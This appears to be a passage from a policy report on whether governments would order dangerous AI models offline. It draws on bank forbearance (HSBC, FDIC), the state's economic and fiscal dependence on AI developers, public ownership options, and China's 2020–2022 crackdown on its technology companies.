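A conviction could have done far more damage than a fine. Under American law, if a nationally chartered bank is convicted of money laundering, its regulator must hold a hearing on whether to withdraw its charter. Prosecutors also remembered the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after they charged it in 2002. In September 2012 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, warned the head of the Federal Reserve in a letter that action against HSBC could threaten financial stability.

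In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion and accept an outside monitor for five years. In return, the Justice Department put off prosecution and eventually dropped the charges. According to a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the department's own money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting the bank, but the department's leaders overruled them because they feared a financial disaster. In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

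Officials probably overestimated the danger. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and neither lost its licence or set off a panic. But their crimes did not trigger the automatic hearing, and regulators had time to prepare. For the prosecutors in the HSBC case, charging the bank carried a small chance of an enormous loss, for which the public would have blamed them, while settling brought them only criticism for being soft.

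### What carries over to an AI developer

The fear that trouble will spread is a much better reason to spare a bank than an AI developer. Depositors who see one bank close may withdraw their money from others, but customers who lose access to one company's model will mostly move to a competitor, which gains from the closure. Trouble could still spread if a model had a flaw that other models shared, or if its developer stopped paying its lenders and landlords. Even for banks, economists disagree about how much damage panic does. In the Mercatus Center's *Emil Verner on Banking Crises, Credit Booms, and the Rise of Populism*, Verner, a finance professor, stresses the losses that banks had made before they failed.

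Secrecy is also harder to defend for AI models than for banks. A supervisor who conceals a bank's weakness may prevent a run and so help the bank survive, but concealing a dangerous fault in an AI model does not make the model safer, except when publicity would show attackers how to exploit it.

Closing an insured bank can force the state to find billions at once, and a shortage of money caused much of the delay in the 1980s. Ordering a developer to withdraw an AI model doesn't require that money, so an AI regulator has one less reason to delay. But when the FDIC waits too long, its own insurance fund bears the loss, which gives it a reason to act sooner next time. An AI regulator lacks that reason because the harm from its delay falls on other people.

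AI officials will also have vaguer evidence than bank supervisors, who delayed even though they had capital ratios and loan records. Agarwal and colleagues found that state and federal grades differed most on a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Nearly every judgement about whether an AI model is too dangerous to run involves at least that much discretion.

"Too big to fail" usually refers to a company that has run out of money, which the government can let fail by refusing a rescue. A dangerous AI developer may be profitable, or have investors willing to cover its losses, and will keep operating until someone orders it to stop. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government backstop for its borrowing, an idea the company soon disowned, but refusing such support wouldn't take any models offline. The studies of forbearance are therefore a better guide to AI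 than the history of bailouts, because an insolvent bank with insured deposits also keeps operating until someone acts. The HSBC case is closer still, because HSBC was solvent and the problem was its conduct.

A bank's services usually keep running after regulators close it. JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual's business at once. American law requires the authorities to choose whichever sale or liquidation costs the insurance fund least, a rule Kress criticises in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* for making the financial system more concentrated. In 34 of the 40 emerging-market cases Brown and Dinç counted, the government took control of the bank and kept it operating. Neither a sale nor a government takeover works for a dangerous AI model, because it stays dangerous under a new owner.

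Delaying a bank's closure is also attractive because a supervisor can still close the bank later but can't reverse the closure if the economy recovers. By contrast, a government can order an AI model offline and let it return a week later if the concern proves unfounded, so the wish to keep options open is a poor reason to put off a temporary withdrawal.

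## How far the state depends on its AI developers

Officials may fear that withdrawing an AI model would harm the economy, tax receipts and their own departments, even though, unlike a bank failure, it wouldn't oblige the government to pay off depositors. Most of the figures people quote for the state's dependence on AI developers cover the whole AI industry. A government would lose much less by acting against one company or one of its products.

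### Economic growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Slok (2026) calculates in *The Daily Spark*, a newsletter from the investment firm Apollo, that AI investment accounted for about 65% of growth over the latest three quarters. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, uses a broad measure of technology investment and puts its share of growth at 50.2% for the year to the second quarter.

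Both estimates include money that goes abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company pays $1 billion for servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP stays the same. If it spends the money on construction in Texas, GDP rises by nearly the full amount.

AI's share of economic growth is much smaller after subtracting imports. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been larger without imported equipment, since net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 points off growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third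 quarter.

Economists disagreed just as widely about 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed 92% of growth in the first half to information processing equipment and software. Goldman Sachs's chief economist later said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth over the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | AI or technology's share of growth | Imports subtracted? |
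|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Gizmodo | First half of 2025 | 92% | No |
| Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | 2025 | About zero | Yes |
| Fed economists, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | 35% | Yes |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% | No |
| Slok | Three quarters to autumn 2026 | 65% | No |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Yes |

If AI investment stopped, the imports would stop too, so the lower figures are the better guide to how much production the country would lose directly. The percentages also depend on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. One percentage point of growth from AI is a third of the total when the economy grows by 3%, but all of it when the economy grows by 1%.

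AI also supports growth indirectly. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that share price gains, largely due to AI, drove the rise in consumer spending. But he thinks the boom diverts construction workers and chips from other kinds of investment, some of which would recover if AI companies spent less.

### Share prices and debt

In March 2026 the eight most valuable American technology companies were worth $22 trillion and made up 36% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At the peak of the dot-com bubble, the top eight made up 15%. About 60% of Americans own shares, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank, lists regulatory intervention among the events that could cause losses across many investors' portfolios at once.

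Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by two to four cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If the eight companies lost a fifth of their value, shareholders would lose $4.4 trillion. At three cents per dollar, spending would fall by about $130 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of GDP. The effect on the United States would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares. A fall of that size would hurt any president, but it would require a shock to the whole industry, and none of the eight companies develops only AI models.

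Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its offer price of $83 a share valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company raised about $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned Dario Amodei that the sale could bring risk into the financial system.

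OpenAI has postponed its initial public offering to the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in an earlier plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

A stock market listing changes who would complain about a government order to halt. While Anthropic was private, such an order would mostly have hurt venture investors, a few large technology companies and staff. Now it could also hurt small shareholders and, as index funds buy the shares, people saving for retirement.

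The debt behind data centres is harder to trace. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's first close examination of this debt, in November 2026. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them.

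Seven large technology companies also had more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt. Over $1 trillion was for leases that had not started. The rest was mostly for take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service, and for guarantees of the future value of buildings or their equipment. The Fed cautions that this total isn't directly comparable with debt. It is a maximum, spread over many years, and the companies will get computing capacity in return for much of it.

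Long-term lenders such as pension funds and insurers provide much of the money, and they can't withdraw it overnight as bank depositors can. Slok therefore expects any correction to be slower and more orderly than in earlier technology busts, though his firm, Apollo, invests in this kind of debt, so he has an interest in that view. Fed governor Michael Barr is more worried, and warned that investors may sell more heavily in a panic because they can't tell who holds the risk.

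### Tax

States, counties and the federal government collect different taxes from the AI boom, so they would lose different things if it stopped.

California taxes the shares employees receive as pay, and any later gains, at up to 13.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). If employees of AI companies had $20 billion of taxable income from shares in one year, the state would collect up to about $2.7 billion. This revenue is unreliable even if the government takes no action against the companies. After the dot-com crash, California's revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by more than half within two years.

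Counties tax data centres as property. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, they have recently provided more than a third of the county's general revenue. Much of that revenue comes from taxing the computers inside, which lose value quickly and need regular replacement. The county collects this tax whichever developer uses the computers, so it would lose little if one AI company closed and another took over the space. It would lose much more if demand for computing fell everywhere.

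The federal government also taxes employees' shares, at up to 37%, but for now it collects less from the companies' profits. Under a tax law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips can reduce that year's federal tax by $2.1 billion. Without the law, the company would spread the same deductions over several years, so the government mostly collects the tax later, provided the company stays profitable. The law also lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. A developer with no taxable profit pays no federal tax on profits. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, although much of that was a one-off charge and accounting losses differ from taxable ones.

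Fear of losing tax revenue should therefore matter more to California and to counties with data centres than to the federal government. Counties control many building permits. Federal officials are the best placed to withdraw a model because they control exports and emergency powers, and they have the weakest tax reason to leave it online.

### Reliance on particular models

Governments also use the developers' models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That summer, several developers offered their products to federal agencies for about a dollar or less per agency. Low prices encourage agencies to build their work around a product, but having several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that companies and public authorities rely heavily on a few outside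 providers, which raises the risk of disruption.

How fast a customer can switch developers depends on how it uses the model. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise documents can switch to a competitor's product within minutes. A company whose software sends requests to a model may need to change only a few lines of code, and large cloud services offer models from several developers. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to test its software again. If an AI agent can spend money or change records, careful testing could take weeks.

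Military users face further delays because security officials must approve a model before it can run on a classified network. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic early in 2026, President Trump gave the department six months to phase out the company's products. The government could presumably have moved faster in an emergency, but with more disruption. This dependence is a real reason for caution, but a government can reduce it beforehand by keeping a second model approved and tested.

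Competitors also need enough chips to serve the customers who switch. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all use, and the others can expand their capacity by a tenth. They can absorb only 6 of the 40 percentage points at once, so most of the displaced customers must wait or pay more. If the developer withdraws only its newest model, it can use the same chips to run an older one. If it closes, its cloud suppliers can rent the chips to competitors, but that takes time.

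### The backstop affair

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. A government guarantee would lead lenders to accept lower interest rates, because taxpayers would cover their losses if the borrower failed to pay. After a public outcry, she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

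David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five leading developers and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted a guarantee. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, adding that the economy would be fine, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*.

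Later that month Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession." The Open Markets Institute treats this as an early, veiled plea for a bailout. But Sacks's two statements are compatible, because a government can regard each developer as replaceable and still fear letting the whole boom end. Such a government should be fairly willing to stop one company, as long as it can persuade investors that the others are free to continue.

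In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was a bailout, because it gains more from the impression that the government would never let it fail. That impression makes lenders and foreign governments more willing to sign deals with OpenAI, and politicians who consider withdrawing support have to worry about causing a crash. Friar's remark damaged this strategy by forcing the White House to rule out a bailout, a possibility OpenAI would have preferred to leave unclear.

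### Are AI companies too big to fail?

Furman has argued that AI companies are unlike banks, whose debts to depositors and to one another can make one failure cause others. An AI developer gets much of its money from shareholders, whom no one has to repay if the company fails. The Open Markets Institute agrees that a technology crash wouldn't spread the way a banking crisis does. It also argues that the industry isn't vital to the economy, and that the government should deal with any wider damage without rescuing the companies.

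Leicht accepts that the fear of a crash gives developers influence, but thinks a government rescue is unlikely. The government rescued Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, and the carmakers in 2008–2009 largely to protect jobs in politically important states such as Michigan. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which presidential candidates rarely have to compete for. Its strategic value would also be harder to defend after a crash, since critics would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn enough money. Other companies could reuse its data centres, and voters would probably resent the rescue.

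The AI industry might not survive OpenAI's failure. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, described to Axios how the damage might spread. Other companies buy chips partly because they fear falling behind OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, they might buy fewer, and perhaps half of the investment lifting American growth would stop. Chips also serve as collateral for loans, so lenders would lose money as chip prices fell. Even so, Singh didn't expect the government to rescue OpenAI.

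This chain of events starts with a collapse in demand for AI. A safety order against one developer would leave that demand in place, and competitors taking on its customers would need more chips, which would support the value of the collateral. Apart from a flaw shared by other models, the main danger would be that investors expected the government to stop the other developers next. An official who fears financial contagion therefore has little reason to avoid issuing an order, but does have a reason to explain its limits clearly.

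### Withdrawing a model or closing the company

Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan, or about $90 million a day. If half of this came from one model and the government took that model offline for two weeks, about $630 million in revenue would be affected. If half of that went to competitors and the rest moved to Anthropic's older models, Anthropic would lose about $315 million, less than 0.4% of what it raised in November.

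Anthropic's shareholders might lose more on paper. If they came to expect further orders and the share price fell 5% below the offer price, the company's value would drop by $75 billion. That wouldn't stop the company from paying its staff and suppliers.

Closing Anthropic would be far more expensive. Shareholders could lose nearly the whole $1.5 trillion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to find new customers for the $276.2 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy. If they resold it at 70% of the agreed price, they would lose about $83 billion over the life of the contracts. Google and Amazon would also lose money on their Anthropic shares.

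| Who bears the cost | One model offline for two weeks | Company closed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Use an older or competing model, with some retesting | Move all their work, perhaps waiting for capacity |
| Shareholders and staff | Some lost sales and a lower share price | Most of the company's value, and jobs |
| Cloud companies and lenders | Very little, because payments continue | Unpaid contracts until new tenants arrive |
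| Government | Temporary loss of one model | Replacing a supplier, lower tax revenue and demands for aid |

A government that cites GDP or the stock market to explain why it won't withdraw a single model is citing the cost of a much larger action. Those figures are relevant to a long halt of every American developer, and partly relevant to closing one of the largest companies, mainly because of the contracts it would leave unpaid.

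### Public ownership

If the government owned part of an AI developer, it might find it easier to give the company orders, but it would lose money when those orders reduced the company's value. For example, a 10% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $150 billion. If withdrawing a model lowered the share price by 5%, the government would lose $7.5 billion on paper. Closing the company could cost it the full $150 billion, and opponents of the closure would have a simple figure to quote.

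A government can own a minority stake in a company without gaining much control over it. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The state therefore has a financial interest in Intel's success but little power to restrain the company.

A golden share gives the state a veto over certain decisions but little or no financial interest. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. A golden share in an AI developer could include the right to stop a training run or a release, but officials would still decide how to use it. When US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois that September, the administration used its new power to keep the plant working.

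Full nationalisation would give the government the most control, since it could stop the work without first persuading or suing a private owner. But it would have to buy the company, and a price of $1.5 trillion is more than the United States spends on defence in a year. After spending that much, the government would have a strong reason to keep the models running. Safety officials might also have to overrule other officials whose careers depended on the project.

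Evidence from other industries suggests that governments are more lenient with organisations they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). The public ones broke American environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalised. Many belonged to local governments, which federal and state regulators can't easily punish without hurting taxpayers. A federally owned AI developer would be even harder to punish, because its regulator and its owner would be parts of the same government.

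State ownership doesn't always prevent a shutdown. The German state of Baden-Württemberg agreed to buy 45% of the energy company EnBW in December 2010 for about €4.7 billion. Three months later, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, German authorities took the country's oldest reactors offline, including two of EnBW's, and the reactors never restarted. EnBW was by then almost entirely publicly owned, and it did not join private energy companies in their constitutional complaints against the nuclear phase-out. Public ownership removed that legal obstacle, but it also meant that taxpayers bore part of the loss.

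A government could reduce its dependence on private AI developers by building its own models. *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues for "public AI", meaning models that public institutions develop and run for public benefit. If government departments could fall back on such a model, stopping a private developer would disrupt them less. The public model would only need to handle essential work for a few weeks, so it could be less capable than the best commercial ones. But the state might also be reluctant to stop the public developer, so someone outside the agency running the model would need the power to switch it off.

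## China's crackdown on its technology companies, 2020–2022

Between November 2020 and July 2022, the Chinese government acted against several of the country's most valuable private companies. It halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined the online retailer Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi, and outlawed most for-profit school tutoring. Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*. The crackdown is the clearest recent exception to the expectation that states protect the companies their economies depend on.

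### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay and arranged consumer loans. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who had co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Four regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. *Tech companies and investors respond to China's regulatory crackdown* (Mulrenan, 2021) reports that the sale would have raised $37 billion, more than any previous share sale.

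The regulators objected mainly to the way Ant lent. Its consumer loans had reached more than 1.5 trillion yuan by June 2020, according to Aviva Investors (2021). Banks supplied nearly all of that money, and Ant kept only about 2% of the loans on its own books. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If the rule had applied to all of Ant's consumer lending, Ant's own share would have risen from about 30 billion yuan to 450 billion. Ant could have stayed in business, but it would have looked much more like a bank, and investors pay far less for banks than for technology companies.

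On 24 December 2020 the antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, raided Alibaba, which had forbidden merchants on its site from also selling on competing sites. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.228 billion yuan ($2.78 billion). The fine was a Chinese record, but Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) points out that it was only 4% of Alibaba's 2019 revenue in China, although the law allowed up to 10%. The American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid 8% in 2015. Alibaba's shares rose by more than 6% on the next trading day, presumably because investors had feared a harsher penalty.

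The regulator also gave Alibaba a list of 16 requirements and told it to report on its compliance for three years. On 13 April officials called in 34 internet companies, gave them a month to correct similar practices and had each one publish a promise to obey the law.

### Didi and the tutoring companies

Didi began trading in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after Chinese officials had warned it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review of the company, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Existing users could still book rides, but Didi could not sign up new customers. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. It lost over 90% of its market value after the investigation began, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *China's Big Tech*.

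On 21 July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and two of its executives 1 million yuan each. *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022) translates the decision and an official's explanation of it. The CAC found 16 violations, including collecting too much facial recognition data from passengers and storing nearly 58 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. It also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with regulators and of handling data in ways that seriously affected national security. The national security accusation was the most serious, but the CAC kept the details secret, so nobody outside the government can check it.

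Tutoring companies fared worst. On 24 July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Shares in TAL Education fell 71% on the day reports of the change appeared, according to BloombergQuint's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Its Technology Giants*. New Oriental, another large tutoring company, laid off about 60,000 people that year. Regulators also told food-delivery platforms to ensure their workers earned at least the local minimum income, and the largest platform, Meituan, lost $60 billion of market value in two trading sessions.

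| Target | Who acted | Legal basis | What the action stopped | Later penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Four financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | Listing rules and draft lending rules | The share sale | Restructuring and a fine of nearly $1 billion |
| Alibaba | Antitrust regulator | Anti-Monopoly Law | Exclusive deals with merchants | $2.78 billion fine |
| Didi | CAC | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | New downloads and registrations | $1.2 billion fine |
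| Tutoring companies | Communist Party and State Council | A joint policy document | For-profit teaching of school subjects | None needed, since most of the business was gone |

Only the tutoring order took away a service that many people were using. Alipay, Alibaba's shops and Didi's rides kept running throughout. The action against these three large platforms, like the break-up of AT&T, therefore disrupted customers less than taking a popular AI model offline would.

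Legal limits did little to slow the government. Two of the laws the CAC used against Didi took effect months after its review began, and it could apply them because it found that the violations were continuing. The companies generally gave in without challenging the government in court.

### Why years of leniency ended so suddenly

China has had an antitrust law since 2008, and Alibaba's competitors had complained for years about its exclusive deals. Regulators did very little about them until late 2020.

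In *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) attributes both the leniency and the severity to how Chinese regulators keep their jobs. They answer to the leaders above them, not to voters or, in practice, to courts. A regulator's worst mistake is to work against what the leadership wants, so each agency watches for signals from the top. Zhang calls this a "dynamic pyramid", marked by hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

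In the 2010s China's leaders signalled support for internet companies. In 2015 the government adopted Internet Plus, a plan first proposed by Tencent's head, Pony Ma, to modernise older industries with online technology. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that regulators at the time avoided strict rules because they did not want to seem to obstruct the leadership's plans. They took no action on some mergers involving companies with foreign investors. The companies encouraged this leniency. They promised jobs and growth, their executives sat in national political bodies, and some of their shareholders came from politically powerful families.

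When the leadership turned against the platforms in late 2020, the same officials had an incentive to overreact. A harsh penalty demonstrated an agency's loyalty and won it jurisdiction that other agencies would otherwise take. Regulators had no reason to stop when companies cooperated readily. By this account, the same incentives produced both the long delay and the overreaction.

Zhang's model explains how the campaign spread better than why it began, because it assumes that a change of mind among top leaders starts a campaign. She points to financial risk as the reason for acting against Ant. The central bank had learned from the failures of Anbang, an insurer, and Baoshang Bank, which the Tomorrow Group controlled, that a financial company with one dominant owner and unclear accounts could leave the state to cover its losses. It began tightening rules on financial technology companies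 in 2018 and drafted more in the summer of 2020. Ant rushed its share sale, dropped the word "Financial" from its name and described itself as a technology company. Investors were about to value it at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. If Ant had failed after that, the central bank would have had to deal with the damage.

This explanation fits the record for Ant well. The central bank had been working on the problem for more than two years before Ma's speech, so the speech looks like the trigger at most. But the explanation cannot account for a fine for exclusive contracts, the action against a taxi app or the end of private tutoring.

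Another common explanation is that the Communist Party wanted to reduce the power of leading businessmen. BloombergQuint notes that Alibaba, Tencent and Ant together were worth nearly $2 trillion in 2020, far more than the largest state-owned companies, and that the party had grown worried about the internet companies' influence. Zhang finds this explanation too simple, because the government had good regulatory reasons to act in every case. But most of those reasons had existed for years. Exclusive contracts harmed merchants as much in 2015 as in 2020, so the harm alone cannot explain the timing of the regulator's raid on Alibaba. A political decision must be part of the explanation, even if the party's motive was not simply control.

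Concerns about inequality and data security explain other parts of the campaign. Private tutoring made children expensive to raise and gave richer families an advantage, and delivery workers' low pay was a visible grievance. In August 2021 Xi Jinping made "common prosperity" a leading theme, and Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan on it. Data security best explains the action against Didi, which had detailed maps of Chinese people's journeys and had just listed in the United States, where regulators demanded access to Chinese companies' audit papers.

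The most convincing account combines these explanations. Several agencies already had grievances against the companies, but a decade of official support for the companies had kept them from acting. Once the leadership withdrew that support, the agencies all acted at about the same time.

### What the campaign cost

Estimates of the lost market value range from hundreds of billions of dollars to several trillion, depending on the companies and dates they use. China's five largest technology companies lost nearly half their combined value in about two and a half years, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. Investment in the sector in the first quarter of 2022 was 76.7% lower than a year earlier. The crackdown did not cause all of these declines. China's economy was slowing, the United States was threatening to expel Chinese companies from its exchanges, and American technology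 shares also fell heavily in 2022.

The fines on Alibaba, Didi and Ant came to about $5 billion, or 0.5% of the $1 trillion loss in market value. Investors were mostly reacting to lower expected profits and to uncertainty about which company or business model would be targeted next. Alibaba's shares rose when the company learned the size of its fine, which suggests that the uncertainty mattered a great deal.

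Consumers gained little from the crackdown. Zhang told The Wire China that competition had hardly changed, and that the new data rules hurt small companies more than large ones because small companies found it harder to pay for compliance. Fewer new companies entered the market after investors became fearful.

### The retreat

The government changed its tone on 16 March 2022, at a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee under Vice-Premier Liu He. Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022) reported that the committee wanted the "rectification" of large platforms finished as soon as possible, through "standard, transparent, and predictable regulation". Other departments now had to consult the financial regulators before adopting any policy that could move markets. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent rose more than 20%, according to Fortune's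 *Beijing's pledge to 'boost the economy' acknowledged investors' top concerns* (2022).

The remaining cases took more than a year to close. Didi was fined in July 2022, and the CAC let it sign up new users again in January 2023, the same month Ma gave up control of Ant. In July 2023 financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and Tencent's payment company about 3 billion. Investors and journalists saw the Ant fine as the end of the crackdown, as Lilian Zhang describes in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*. A share buyback that Ant announced that month valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value just before its failed listing.

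On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Caixin's *President Xi Meets With Jack Ma and Other Tycoons* (2025) highlighted the presence of Ma, who had largely vanished from public life since late 2020. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also attended. Xi promised easier financing and told officials to stop arbitrary fines and inspections, according to the official account translated in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. He also said that no company could escape responsibility for breaking the law.

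Such meetings are a poor guarantee of government support. Xi held a similar one in July 2020, when he told business leaders that protecting companies meant protecting the country's productive forces. The government halted Ant's listing less than four months later.

### Did the cost cause the retreat?

The timing suggests that economic trouble led Beijing to ease the crackdown. *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* (Levine and Li, 2022) reports that Liu He called the March 2022 meeting in reaction to plunging share prices and rapidly worsening growth forecasts. Chinese shares and bonds fell that week on a scale not seen since 2008, as several economic threats arrived together, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing's message to financial markets*. The country's troubles that spring included Covid lockdowns and a property slump.

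The Chinese government tolerated heavy losses to shareholders in the targeted companies for more than a year. It did not reverse the policies responsible when Meituan lost $60 billion in market value in two days, or when TAL lost most of its value in one. It softened the campaign when the trouble reached the whole economy, which it had promised to expand by about 5.5% in 2022.

The crackdown had also achieved many of its aims by then. Ant was restructuring, Alibaba had dropped its exclusive contracts, the tutoring companies had closed or changed business, and the new data laws were in force. A campaign that has met its aims will end even if it does no economic harm. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, expressed doubt at the time that the March statement was a real change of policy, and the Didi fine four months later supports that doubt. The economic slowdown probably made the campaign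 end sooner and more gently, but the companies did not regain their old freedom.

The losses had a more lasting effect on the regulators. In December 2023 the video games regulator published draft limits on spending in games. Lawyers had seen earlier versions and expected most of the contents, but shares in game companies still crashed, and the regulator took the draft off its website a month later. Zhang concluded that officials who remembered the crackdown would be extremely cautious. A government that has shown it is willing to hurt its large companies can therefore become more reluctant to do so again.

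### Why the platforms were easier targets than AI developers

The crackdown shows that a government can be willing to accept a loss of $1 trillion to discipline its own companies. It doesn't settle whether Beijing would accept such a loss to halt its leading AI developers, because Beijing gave up little that it regarded as strategic. It wanted chips, AI and advanced manufacturing, and was already promoting the companies that made them. According to *High Wire*, the crackdown steered investors away from consumer services and towards the technologies China needs to overtake the United States. An official focused on rivalry with America could see weakening food-delivery and shopping companies as a way to compete harder.

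No foreign rival stood to take over the business either. China blocked Google and Facebook, and Uber had sold its Chinese operation to Didi in 2016. Merchants who left Alibaba usually went to JD.com or Pinduoduo, both Chinese. Coming second to another country would therefore have done China almost no harm. The same is true of Bitcoin mining, where Chinese authorities cut off miners' electricity in 2021.

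The crackdown on platforms also affected AI, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had some of China's best AI researchers and computing facilities, and lower profits left them less to spend on both. Start-ups lost foreign investors. But in 2021 few officials anywhere expected chatbots to become central to national power, so this damage is better evidence that Beijing lacked foresight than that it was willing to sacrifice AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the United States sharply restricted chip sales to China, and both events gave Beijing more reason to keep its technology companies strong.

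China stopped Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech and had Didi's app removed from stores four days after that company's listing. If China's leaders decided that an AI model threatened them, the legal process would probably not delay them for long either. By Zhang's account, the decision would have to come from the leadership. Until then, regulators who saw a danger would be inclined to keep quiet, since raising an alarm would put them at odds with official policy.

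### How Beijing treats its AI developers

In April 2024 Zhang predicted that regulators would again do too little, and that they were very unlikely to take aggressive action against large AI companies. The CAC's first draft of the rules on generative AI, in 2023, had been strict, but companies complained, and ministries responsible for growth got it weakened within three months. The final rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a developer that trains a model and uses it internally, which is when a dangerous capability would first appear. Within two weeks of the rules taking effect, the government had approved 11 companies' products.

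Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to investors and officials that the state supports the industry. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both include a general AI law, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

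The state has been much firmer about technology leaving the country. A start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan developed Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off its staff in China. It was legally Singaporean when the American company Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, later ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (China Money Network, 2026). By June 2026 Meta had cut Manus off from its data and operations, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026).

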